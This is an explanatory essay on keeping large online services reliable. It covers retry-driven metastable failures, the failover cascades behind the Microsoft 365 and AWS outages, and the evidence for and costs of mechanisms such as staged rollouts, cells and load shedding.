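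Priorities based on the action don't help to choose between two people doing the same thing. Refusing requests at random would make the service unreliable for everyone. WeChat instead refuses them by user ID, which gives some people a working service and others almost none, and reshuffles the users every hour so that the same people are not always last. It also tried basing priority on the login session, but users found that logging out and back in could improve their place, and the extra logins added to the overload. Breakwater's choice is less deliberate. When credits are scarce, it favors clients whose requests it is already processing, because it can send them new credits along with the replies.

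Dropping some requests creates more load than it removes, so importance is not the only consideration when choosing what to drop. Goh (2018) advises engineers to avoid dropping requests that are known to cause retry storms.

### Metastable failures

In the earlier example, the server recovered once the surge had passed and the queue had drained. With retries, it might never recover. Suppose it normally receives 80 requests a second, and callers who get no answer within two seconds try again, up to twice. A brief fault lets the queue grow past 200. Every request now times out, so callers try three times each, and the server receives 240 attempts a second when it can handle only 100. The fault ends, but the queue stays too long and the retries continue. The server could answer all 80 callers a second if it skipped requests that callers had abandoned, but it keeps spending time on them.

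Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a *trigger* starts an overload, and feedback, called the *sustaining effect*, keeps it going after the trigger has ended. The paper gives simplified examples from Facebook. Brooker welcomed it but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems.

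In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues showed how narrow the margin can be. They ran the MongoDB database on three servers, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries, and briefly removed most of the main server's processor capacity.

| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
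| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients made about 20,000 attempts a second, and goodput fell by around 90%. The server had its full processor capacity back for the rest of the 500-second test.

Other sustaining effects reduce capacity instead of adding load. After a cache loses its contents, the overloaded database may answer so slowly that requests time out before the program can refill the cache, so the cache stays empty. At Twitter, a load test filled a service's queue. The waiting requests used up memory, so the program spent more time freeing memory and less on requests, which lengthened the queue further. The success rate was still falling even after operators had cut the load to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level. Enough load shedding eventually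 stopped the fall, but the rate stayed below the company's target until operators restarted the service.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports lacked the detail to confirm the classification. The 21 included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty releases and undetected bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a jump in load. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents, so the study provides little evidence of how often smaller metastable failures occur.

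### How operators escape

Many engineers start by fixing the trigger, for example by rolling back a release. That works only if they finish before the failure starts to sustain itself. After that, they have to break the loop. In more than half of the incidents, engineers did this by shedding load. Others restarted servers to empty the queues, added capacity or changed a policy, such as the number of retries.

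Huang and colleagues derive how far the load must fall. If feedback can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C, a system always recovers when its normal load is below

capacity ÷ (w_L × w_C)

With two retries, w_L is 3, so the server in the example is safe below about 33 requests a second. At 80 requests a second it is *vulnerable*, meaning it works well until a large enough trigger occurs. If callers retry without limit, the server isn't safe at any load.

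Running every service at a third of its capacity would be very expensive, and Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is unrealistic and sometimes impossible. A retry budget is a cheaper option. Under the formula, a budget of 10% lowers w_L to about 1.1, which raises the safe load to about 91 requests a second if nothing reduces the server's capacity.

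Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that shedding load treats a symptom of the underlying fault, which is a cycle between parts that each act to stabilize themselves. For example, a client that retries to get its answer lengthens the server's queue. In their simulation, a server that can process 35 requests per time step receives 30 new ones, and clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. After a long enough surge, the backlog grows without limit.

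They prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve new requests first. The 30 new requests then get immediate answers and never turn into retries, which leaves room for 5 retries per step. No client has to be refused or wait longer between attempts.

Google advises servers to treat new requests and retries alike. This advice assumes that only a few servers are overloaded, so a request that is refused quickly can go to another server with room. When the whole service is overloaded, no other server has room, and serving new requests first makes more sense.

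### Predicting metastable failures

Load tests could reveal whether a service is vulnerable, but there are too many combinations of load, timeout, queue length and retry policy to try them all. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at AWS narrow them down. A mathematical model, which takes seconds to run, estimates whether the queue and the number of pending retries will tend to shrink or grow from each starting point. A simulation then checks the suspicious settings in minutes. An emulator, which runs on real infrastructure but only imitates the work, takes hours. Engineers test the actual service last.

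Their example is a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, with a five-second timeout and five retries. The researchers simulated a surge to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35. This follows from the rule for bounded queues, because a full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, so every request times out, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of only 3.5 seconds.

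The emulator confirmed the failure, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation. The mathematical model is less accurate, especially when retries multiply the load heavily. Isaacs and colleagues called for better ways to fit it to data. Later that year, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) presented a method for building such models from a description of the system and measurements of its behavior. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model that predicts whether a system has any metastable states.

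All these models can reveal only the feedback loops that someone has included in them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, a pattern that engineers looking for overload could easily miss. Without first having to locate the fault, they redesigned the program that manages those servers and proved that the new version always settles after certain kinds of shock. The proof covers only those kinds, and they expect new ones to expose new weaknesses, as happens in computer security.

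## When protective mechanisms spread a failure

*Failover* means automatically moving work from a failed component to a healthy one. It hides many small failures from users, but if the healthy components can't handle the extra work, they fail too. Outages at AWS in October 2025 and at Microsoft in November 2026 both grew this way.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on November 12, 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day. It also affected the chat and meeting service Teams, file storage and administrators' tools. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that some doctors could not send patients updates about their medication.

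Customers reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through a set of servers called the network gateway. In July, Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. It rolled out the update in stages over several weeks, and the update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) in Information Age, which obtained the preliminary report of November 15.

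The update contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load. Parts of a Windows process competed for the same *lock*, which lets only one of them use shared data at a time. Work waiting for the lock piled up until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem is worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft missed the defect because its load tests concentrated on weaker machines.

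About 15 hours before the outage, Teams had a fault of its own. Teams can use either of two independent gateway systems, and it failed over to the one that carries Exchange. A few gateway servers then began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. When American traffic reached its daily peak, more servers locked up. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from those servers to healthy ones, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

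Microsoft's final report, published on November 20 (Microsoft, 2026), attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. The difference matters because maintenance, unlike a fault, can be postponed when another service has just failed over. The final report also lists the American peak as a third condition, alongside the lost capacity and the Teams traffic. During the outage, Microsoft had instead blamed a network capacity upgrade and a later network change.

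Microsoft considers the three conditions normal, even in combination, and says they would have done no harm without the defect. But CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* reports that an earlier outage, in January 2026, also followed a loss of capacity during maintenance.

### How rerouting uses up the margin

If a fraction x of the servers stops and traffic stays the same, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by

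1 ÷ (1 − x)

Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on the rest by 16%. Losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five.

An invented example shows how a few more failures can then bring down the whole system. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers and its peak traffic, including the traffic from Teams, would fully occupy 68 of them. If the software worked properly, the gateway could lose 32 servers and still handle that peak. But suppose a defect makes each server lock up above 80% of its capacity. The gateway then needs 68 ÷ 0.8 = 85 servers, so it can lose only 15, and 14 are already down for maintenance. If two more fail, the remaining 84 each run at 81% and all lock up.

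Load shedding would have prevented this collapse if each of the 84 servers had refused any work above 80% of its capacity. The gateway would then have turned away about 1% of its traffic. However, nobody knew about the 80% limit. A load shedder that reacts to waiting time, like WeChat's, can be set up without knowing the limit, but it would have worked only if delays rose noticeably before the servers locked up.

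Microsoft divides the gateway into "capacity units," with gaps between them to keep a failure in one region from reaching others. The gaps did not stop this failure, which the preliminary report attributed to "a separate issue" that it did not explain. Any rerouting between units can also carry an overload from one to another. AWS's cells avoid this because a healthy cell does not take over a failed cell's customers.

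Engineers took three hours to establish that total traffic had not risen and that the overload came from having too few servers running. Restarting servers did not help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. The overload had become a metastable failure. In the invented example, ten restarted servers would receive almost seven times the traffic they could handle.

Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code. They began installing it 15 hours after the outage started and brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Exchange could not switch to another gateway "for scale reasons." Teams did switch, which protected it but added to the load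 on Exchange.

Smaller failovers can go wrong for the same reason. On June 1, 2026, a cache configuration change forced a Microsoft sign-in service to fail over as European traffic was rising toward its peak. The service ran short of processor time and memory, and some users had trouble for four hours, according to Microsoft's incident notice *MO1329260* (2026).

### AWS, October 2025

In the AWS outage, the first failure came from automation meant to keep a service reachable. Applications find the database DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep the list of addresses up to date. One writes plans for what the list should contain, and the other applies them. Three copies of the second program run in different availability zones so that updates can continue if a zone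 fails.

Late on October 19, 2025, one of the three copies of the automation that updates DynamoDB's address records was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, the check was out of date and it overwrote a newer plan. Meanwhile, another copy was deleting old plans and removed the one the slow copy had just applied. This left DynamoDB's main address record in Northern Virginia empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand. A single copy could not have caused this conflict, although it would have been more vulnerable to the loss of its zone.

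Errors began at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers had restored the record by 2:25 AM. The event lasted until 2:20 PM, so the original fault accounted for less than a fifth of its length. Engineers spent most of the remaining time recovering other systems.

The system that manages the physical hosts for rented virtual machines had to renew its contact with each host regularly, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew a huge number of contacts at once. Many attempts timed out, and the system put them back in the queue. Engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited the incoming work and restarted some of the system's machines.

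New virtual machines could then start again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers tested some new machines before the settings arrived and classified healthy machines as failed. Later tests would pass, so machines kept leaving and rejoining the service. The changing results put more load on the health-check system and slowed it, which triggered failovers away from whole zones and removed more working capacity. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off these automatic failovers and the connection errors stopped. They turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after the virtual machine service had recovered.

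The boundaries between regions mostly contained the failure. All three periods of disruption that AWS lists were in Northern Virginia, and copies of DynamoDB tables in other regions kept answering requests, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Zones gave less protection because the empty address record served the whole region. AWS's support site failed over to another region as planned, but many customers still could not use it because a system that supplied account data was returning invalid answers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system only if it failed to respond.

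AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the bug, so the other regions had been running the same faulty software. They avoided the failure because the bug required an unlucky coincidence of timing, which does not spread between regions. Microsoft's defect required heavy load, and rerouting sent that load to each server in turn. Separation therefore gives some protection even against a bug that every copy shares, provided the trigger does not spread across the boundary.

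### The argument against redundancy

Perrow argued that added safeguards create hidden interactions, and the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In an example from nuclear power, a metal plate that designers had added for safety at the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

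Sagan also pointed out that when people have backups, they may leave a problem for someone else to deal with, or run the system closer to its limits. Taking 14% of a gateway out of service for maintenance, for example, is reasonable only because the other servers can normally carry the load.

A simple model shows how a backup can make matters worse. Suppose each of n copies fails independently with probability p, and each also has a small probability c of failing in a way that disables all the others. The chance of losing the whole system is about

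pⁿ + nc

The first term shrinks with every added copy and the second grows. With p at 1 in 100 and c at 1 in 100,000, the result is:

| Copies | Chance of losing the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0031% |
| 4 | 0.0040% |

The third copy is worth having, but the fourth raises the risk by nearly a third. The model still supports redundancy, since even four copies are about 250 times safer than one. For software, the hard part is estimating c, because any estimate leaves out interactions that nobody foresaw.

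### Hochstein's conjecture

Lorin Hochstein made a related claim about software in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Surfing Complexity, 2017). He proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behavior by a subsystem whose main purpose is reliability.

He gave three examples, all from AWS. In 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system entered one part of a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure presumably meant to tolerate faults. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak.

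Hochstein's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, on Surfing Complexity, adds a reason to expect this pattern. Engineers automate the repairs they make often, so people are left with unfamiliar repairs, where mistakes are more likely. The post also cites Ashby's law, a principle from control theory, which implies that automated protection has to become more complex to handle more kinds of situation.

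The two outages above fit the conjecture, and so does the Cloudflare outage that began with a kill switch. Roblox's 73-hour outage fits less well, because it started in a directory that mainly helped programs find one another. The conjecture is about most major incidents, not all of them, so a few examples for or against it prove little.

It is also hard to test because "involve" is so broad. Every large service has retries, health checks and engineers who intervene, so a determined reader could find one in almost any long outage. Even Microsoft's July update was a fix for an earlier problem. A stricter version would count an incident only if it would have been much smaller without the protective mechanism. AWS's load balancer failures meet that standard, because the errors stopped when engineers turned failover off. Microsoft's outage probably meets it too, but the defect would have stopped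 some servers even without rerouting.

### The same record, two explanations

If the conjecture is true, protective mechanisms may have become the main danger, or they may work so well that few other causes of major incidents remain. The two invented services below have identical outage records.

| Large outages per year | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Without protective mechanisms | 100 | 2 |
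| Prevented by the mechanisms | 99 | 1 |
| Caused by the mechanisms | 2 | 2 |
| Total that occur | 3 | 3 |
| Share that the mechanisms caused | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

Service A's mechanisms reduce its outages from 100 to 3, while Service B's increase them from 2 to 3. Anyone who reads only the outage reports sees the same three incidents at both. Protection can therefore cause a large share of the incidents that occur and still prevent far more than it causes. As it comes closer to preventing every simple failure, its share of incidents approaches 100%, however rarely it does harm.

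Counting outages is not enough either, because a failure that protection causes may be much larger than the ones it prevents. If the 99 outages that Service A avoided would have lasted five minutes each, and the two that the mechanisms caused lasted 10 hours each, the mechanisms saved about 8 hours of downtime and added 20. In Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein calls protective subsystems "a net positive," although he argues that the rare failures they introduce can be much more severe. He gives no measurements of the failures prevented or caused.

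Public records don't show when protective mechanisms worked. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, so a successful failover goes unreported. Research based on such reports has the same limitation. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 597 outages to find out why they still happen despite so much redundancy, but its sample does not include the outages that redundancy prevented.

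Companies could learn more from their own logs if they counted every automatic failover, restart and rollback and recorded whether it helped, made no difference or made things worse. A gateway that caused one outage in 10,000 reroutes would have a much better record than one that caused an outage in every ten. The logs would also have to separate real faults from false alarms, because moving traffic away from a healthy server doesn't prevent an outage.

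A company could get stronger evidence by turning off automatic failover in a random half of its cells and comparing the minutes of service customers lose in each half. This would measure the everyday benefit well, but the worst outages are too rare to appear in a short trial. They may also spread from one half to the other, which would spoil the comparison. To study these outages, engineers could replay past incidents in a simulator with and without failover, although the simulator would include only the interactions they had thought to model.

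### Limits on failover and simpler repairs

After the October outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover away from a zone. For example, if a service needs 70% of its machines to carry its traffic, the limit could be 30%. Slack's load balancers already had a similar safeguard, which sent traffic to every server when too many appeared unhealthy.

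Such a limit works when the health checks are wrong, as they were at AWS. It would have done little for Microsoft, whose servers really had stopped, because keeping them in use would have sent most requests to machines that could not answer. In that kind of failure, each healthy server needs to limit how much redirected work it accepts and refuse the rest. Engineers can also make a failover depend on whether the destination has spare capacity. Some or all of Teams' traffic would then have stayed where it was if the gateway lacked room.

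Another proposal is to keep protective code as simple as possible. *Paper Review* (2016), a blog post about Gunawi and colleagues' study, recommends *crash-only software*, which handles a failure by restarting rather than attempting elaborate repairs. Restarting after a failure uses the same code as an ordinary start, so engineers are more likely to notice bugs in it. But a restart does not reduce the traffic waiting to be served. Microsoft's servers kept failing after restarts, so crash-only programs also need a way to admit work gradually when they restart.

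Ashby's law limits this approach, because a simpler mechanism handles fewer kinds of failure. Hochstein therefore also wants controls that people can use when the automation fails, such as spare capacity and switches that turn off automatic behavior. AWS's engineers had a switch for load balancer failover and knew when to use it, and that knowledge is harder to provide than the switch. InfoQ's *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, an interview with Hochstein, argues that injecting faults can give a system basic robustness but cannot replace what engineers learn from handling complicated real failures.

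A cap on removing capacity will sometimes keep broken machines in service, and a cap on accepting redirected work will sometimes make a server refuse requests it could have handled. These errors are usually small compared with a failover that can remove or overload an entire fleet, and engineers can reproduce them in a test by making a few servers fail.

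## What outage records and studies show about how well it works

Showing that staged rollouts, cells and bulkheads reduce outages overall is harder than testing one of them on a few servers. If they do, a service that uses them should have fewer, smaller or shorter outages than a similar service that doesn't, but companies have published almost no such comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports, surveys and drills.

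### Why fair comparisons are rare

Nearly every large service already has some staging and redundancy, so researchers have no obvious control group. A company can compare its own record before and after adopting a practice, but its traffic and number of changes usually grow in the meantime. Suppose a service has ten outages a year from 1,000 changes and, three years later, ten a year from 4,000 changes. Each change is now a quarter as likely to cause an outage, but customers still experience the same number of outages.

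Prevented outages don't appear in public records, and companies choose which of the remaining outages to describe. *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021) explains that operators want to seem open about failures that reach the news, but worry that customers will misread a status page listing hundreds of small ones. It cites early evidence that operators report some failures only after the media notice them. Official bodies evaluate the safety of cars, but *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability.

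*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection for testing diagnostic tools, contains 429 incident reports from the workplace software company Atlassian and 120 from Azure. Atlassian may fail more often or may publish more of its incident reports, so counts of public reports are a poor guide to which service fails most.

### How many incidents come from changes

Staged rollouts mainly help with incidents triggered by a change, so their value depends on how common those incidents are. Google attributes most of its incidents to new versions and configuration changes. Gunawi and colleagues searched for news about 32 popular services in every month from 2009 to 2015 and found 597 unplanned outages, of which only 242 had a known cause.

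In their published table, upgrades account for 16% of known causes and configuration for 10%. These are shares of the 340 causes listed for 242 outages, since an outage can have several causes. An upgrade or a configuration problem played a part in 81 of the 242 outages, or 33%. Including overload, which load shedding and retry limits address, raises the share to about 40%.

The practices might have confined fewer outages than this, because "upgrade" includes new power equipment and at least one faulty update failed only under heavy use, which a small canary could have missed. They might also have confined more, because some of the 51 outages blamed on bugs may have begun with a release that the reports did not mention.

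*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) uses more detailed internal records to examine severe incidents at Microsoft. Satarin's slides on the study (2023) give the sample as 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, after the researchers excluded about 35% for incomplete reports. Code bugs caused 27% of the incidents, deployment errors 13% and configuration bugs 12.5%, or about 53% together. Engineers ended 22% of the incidents with a rollback. Those incidents almost certainly began with a recent change, so a better canary might have caught some of them early. It would probably have missed others, because canary analysis relies on measurements similar to those used in monitoring, which failed to detect at least 36% of all the incidents.

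Rollbacks and infrastructure changes, such as adding capacity or moving traffic, ended more than 40% of the incidents. Nearly 80% ended without a repair to code or configuration. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Microsoft's own summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, applies the 80% only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs, but the figures in the slides show that it covers all the incidents. Engineers therefore often restore service before correcting the underlying fault, which they can do only if they have an old version or spare capacity to turn to.

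Slack's *Deploy Safety* attributes 73% of the incidents that affected customers to the company's own changes, a higher figure than in either study. The difference may arise partly because Slack counts what triggered an incident, while the Microsoft study classifies its root cause. If a new release overloads a database, Slack would record the release as the trigger, but the Microsoft researchers might record a database problem as the root cause.

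### Slack before and after automatic rollback

In mid-2023, Slack began a program to reduce the harm from its changes. It aimed to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of the fleet, and to detect and reverse it automatically within 10 minutes. A fault that stayed within both limits would do no more harm than one minute of total outage. Slack tracked how many hours change-triggered incidents affected customers.

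Those hours peaked between February and April 2024. By January 2025, they had fallen 90% from the peak, and Slack says it kept making changes at the same rate. At first, software only raised alarms and engineers rolled back by hand. The steep fall came after Slack introduced automatic rollback in April 2024.

Measuring from the worst quarter exaggerates the improvement, since an unusually bad quarter is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. Slack's results also improved in the program's first quarter, when the team had only told engineers about it. Staff used judgment to decide which medium-severity incidents to count. Even so, the timing suggests that automatic rollback caused much of the improvement, because the harm had peaked while engineers were still reversing releases by hand.

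### DORA on speed and stability

DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software teams about their *throughput* (how quickly they deliver changes) and their *stability* (how rarely those changes go wrong). One of its measures of instability is the share of deployments that were unplanned. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is based on nearly 5,000 survey responses.

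The 2025 survey found that AI use was associated with higher throughput but also more instability. In 2024, it had been associated with lower throughput, according to the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025). DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved before stability.

If a team makes more changes and a larger share of them fail, the two effects multiply. A team that makes 50% more releases while its failure rate rises from 4% to 5% has almost twice as many failed releases. Staged rollouts then have more faults to contain, even if they catch the same proportion.

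The DORA survey is weak evidence about staged rollouts. Respondents describe their own teams, and a team that releases quickly and safely may also write better tests or make smaller changes. Comparing results over time is also difficult because in 2025 DORA replaced its performance tiers, which ran from low to elite, with seven team types based on eight measures, including friction and burnout.

### Have large outages become rarer?

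The Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, asks operators each year whether they have had an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the share answering yes fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. That decline is too large to be chance, though the latest drop, from 53% to 50%, could be.

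The most serious outages did not become rarer in the latest year. Among operators who had an outage, 9% called their worst one serious or severe in 2024 and 10% did in 2025. That is about 5% of all operators in each year, although samples of under 800 operators may be too small to show a modest change.

The decline is also weak evidence about staged rollouts or cells, because most of these outages start with problems in the building. Power failures caused 45% of the most recent ones. Better generators and batteries may have reduced outages without any change in how operators release software.

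Publicly reported outages have not declined. Uptime counted 118 in 2020 and 122 in 2025, but it rates the accuracy of these reports as "poor" because they are skewed toward big consumer services and depend on what journalists notice. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for a smaller share of outages in 2025 than they had on average since 2020. Donnellan and colleagues think this is probably because these companies spread their work over several locations, but they do not test the explanation. AWS, Azure and Cloudflare each still had one of the ten major outages Uptime lists for 2025.

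A provider can be more reliable than the systems it replaces and still cause more companies to fail at once. Suppose 100 companies run their own systems, and each is down for 10 hours a year at a different time. If they all move to one provider that is down for 5 hours a year, each company's downtime halves, but all 100 are now down at the same time.

A decade ago, cloud outages could already affect many services at once. Gunawi and colleagues mention Azure failures that affected Xbox Live and 52 other services, and CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages of 2016* described outages as "less common, more damaging." Uptime now attributes the rising cost of outages mainly to the growing number of businesses that depend on a single data center or zone. It is therefore plausible that failures have become more concentrated, but the surveys do not measure how many businesses fail together each year.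 The evidence suggests only that fewer data center operators have outages, with no clear decline in the largest failures.

### Testing a boundary by breaking something

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a failure in a running system, rather than wait for an accident, and watch whether the harm stays where they expect. The best-known tool, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, shuts down individual servers to check that the service keeps working without them.

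*Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes the system Facebook uses to drain traffic from whole data centers. Several times a week, at busy and quiet hours, Facebook runs a drill that drains a working data center as if it had failed. Every quarter, it also runs a harsher "storm test," which cuts off a data center's internal traffic and data copying as well.

The first drills covered only the web servers. They took more than 10 hours, with many interruptions, because engineers kept finding dependencies they had not known about. By 2018, Facebook could move all user-facing traffic out of any data center in under 40 minutes.

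Moving traffic back caused trouble too. In one drill, web traffic returned at minute 55, but a backend it needed was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued until engineers restored the backend at minute 375. After a real network failure, a storage system caught up on missed data at more than ten times its usual rate, using up network capacity and delaying other services. Facebook then limited how much of the network each service could use.

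Maelstrom also shows how a staged rollout and a boundary can work together. A configuration change to Facebook's search system had reached only one data center when it crashed every copy of the program there. Engineers noticed within 2 minutes and moved the traffic away in another 7. Finding the cause took 20 minutes, so waiting for a diagnosis would have more than doubled the time users were affected.

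Facebook has used Maelstrom in more than 100 real outages, but Veeraraghavan and colleagues do not compare total downtime before and after its introduction. After 100 successful drills in a row, the chance that the next one fails could still be 3%, by the rule of three. That figure applies only to failures like those in the drills. Draining a healthy data center shows that traffic can be moved, but not that a harmful request will not move with it. Facebook therefore makes the first step of a real drain small and checks that the receiving data centers remain healthy.

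### Grading the evidence for each mechanism

In the table, "measured" means someone compared results with and without the mechanism, or before and after it. "Cases" means the mechanism visibly limited harm in particular incidents or drills. "Argued" means the support comes mainly from calculations, simulations or design reasoning.

| Mechanism | Grade | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
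| Staged rollout with automatic rollback | Measured | Slack's 90% fall in hours of customer impact | No control group, and a baseline from the worst quarter |
| Canary analysis | Accuracy measured, effect on outages argued | Alarm records at Microsoft and Meta | Little data on missed faults |
| Kill switches | Cases | Google Cloud's recovery in June 2025 | Cloudflare's switch started an outage |
| Draining a zone or data center | Cases | Facebook's drills and search failure | No totals for downtime before and after |
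| Cells and shuffle sharding | Argued | Calculations of blast radius | No count of failures that stayed in one cell |
| Static stability | Argued | Calculations of spare capacity | No comparison with services that add capacity after a failure |
| Retry limits | Measured in experiments | Lower costs in the RetryGuard tests | Researchers chose the overloads |
| Bulkheads and circuit breakers | Argued | Calculations and simulations | Little data from real services |
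| Load shedding | Measured in experiments, with cases | Tests of DAGOR and Breakwater, and Netflix's 2020 failure | Few comparisons during real outages |

The grades partly reflect how easy each mechanism is to test. Researchers can run the same overload with and without a retry limit in an afternoon, but nobody builds a large service both with and without cells to compare them.

Companies that already have cells could still provide better evidence by publishing how many cells each incident reached. Suppose a service has ten cells, and 95 of its 100 incidents stay in one cell while the other 5 reach all ten. The average incident then affects 14.5% of customers, and the 5 shared failures account for about a third of the total harm. The company would also have to allow for any extra incidents caused by running ten cells.

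## What the practices cost

These practices cost companies money even when nothing fails, because they require spare machines that usually stand idle and engineers to maintain the boundaries between parts of the system. Staged rollouts also delay finished work, and the users who receive each change first are more likely to encounter its faults.

### Spare capacity

To remain statically stable after losing one of n zones, a service needs n ÷ (n − 1) times its normal capacity, which is 100% extra with two zones, 50% with three and 20% with six. In an example from AWS's *availability with redundancy*, a service that needs ten machines has to run 20 in two zones but only 15 in three. Adding zones soon stops reducing the total for a small service, because each zone needs a whole number of machines. With four zones, three machines in each would leave only nine after a zone failed, so the service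 needs four in each, or 16 in all.

The ride-hailing company Uber used to run its whole business from two regions, each able to carry all its traffic. Together they had about 4 million processor cores, with average use of around 20%. In *Uber's Failover Architecture*, Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) examined four years of records and found that Uber needed the full reserve for less than 20 hours a year on average. If a core cost $100 a year, the 2 million spare cores would cost Uber $200 million a year, or more than $10 million for each hour it needed all of them.

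Uber could not rent the capacity only when it needed it, because no large cloud provider guarantees hundreds of thousands of cores within minutes. Instead, it now runs less important services on the machines it reserves for the most important ones. If a region fails at a busy time, software shuts many of these services down. Within an hour, it restarts the ones that staff or customers rely on, using machines taken from data analysis and other background work. Uber has freed about a million cores this way. During a 17-hour failover in January 2026, the availability of its core trip service stayed at 99.97%. The change was expensive because a central team of about 50 engineers led the work and every product team had to repair its own services.

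### Why ten pools need more than one

Cells add to the bill because a busy cell cannot borrow servers from a quiet one. Suppose a service has ten groups of customers. At the busiest hour, each group needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the groups vary independently. Engineers provide three standard deviations above the average. Ten separate cells then need

10 × (100 + 3 × 20) = 1,600 servers

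In a single pool, high demand from one group often coincides with low demand from another. The standard deviation of the total is therefore 20 × √10, or about 63, and the pool needs

1,000 + 3 × 63 ≈ 1,190 servers

Splitting the pool raises the total number of servers by 34% and more than triples the headroom, from 190 servers to 600. The increase is smaller if customers tend to be busy at the same time. If the correlation between any two groups' demand is ρ, the standard deviation of total demand is 20 × √(10 + 90ρ).

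| Correlation between groups | Servers in one pool | Servers in ten cells | Extra cost of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,190 | 1,600 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1,445 | 1,600 | 11% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | None |

Cells therefore need little extra capacity for a payroll service whose customers all log in on the same morning, but much more for a service whose customers run large jobs at unpredictable times. The headroom for variable demand and the headroom for losing a zone also multiply. If the service must survive the loss of one of three zones, the independent groups need 2,400 servers in cells, compared with 1,785 in one pool.

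### Delay, and the best length of a wait

A rollout that takes five working days delays features and repairs by up to five working days. If a team merges ten changes a day and rolls out only one version at a time, the next version contains about 50 changes, any of which might be the cause if it fails.

A simple model gives the best bake time. Let c be the cost of each hour of waiting, q the chance that a change is faulty, L the loss if the fault reaches everyone, and τ the average time a fault takes to appear. If faults appear at random times, the chance that one is still hidden after t hours is e^(−t/τ). Ignoring the harm on the canary itself, the expected cost is

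ct + qLe^(−t/τ)

which is lowest when

t = τ × ln(qL ÷ cτ)

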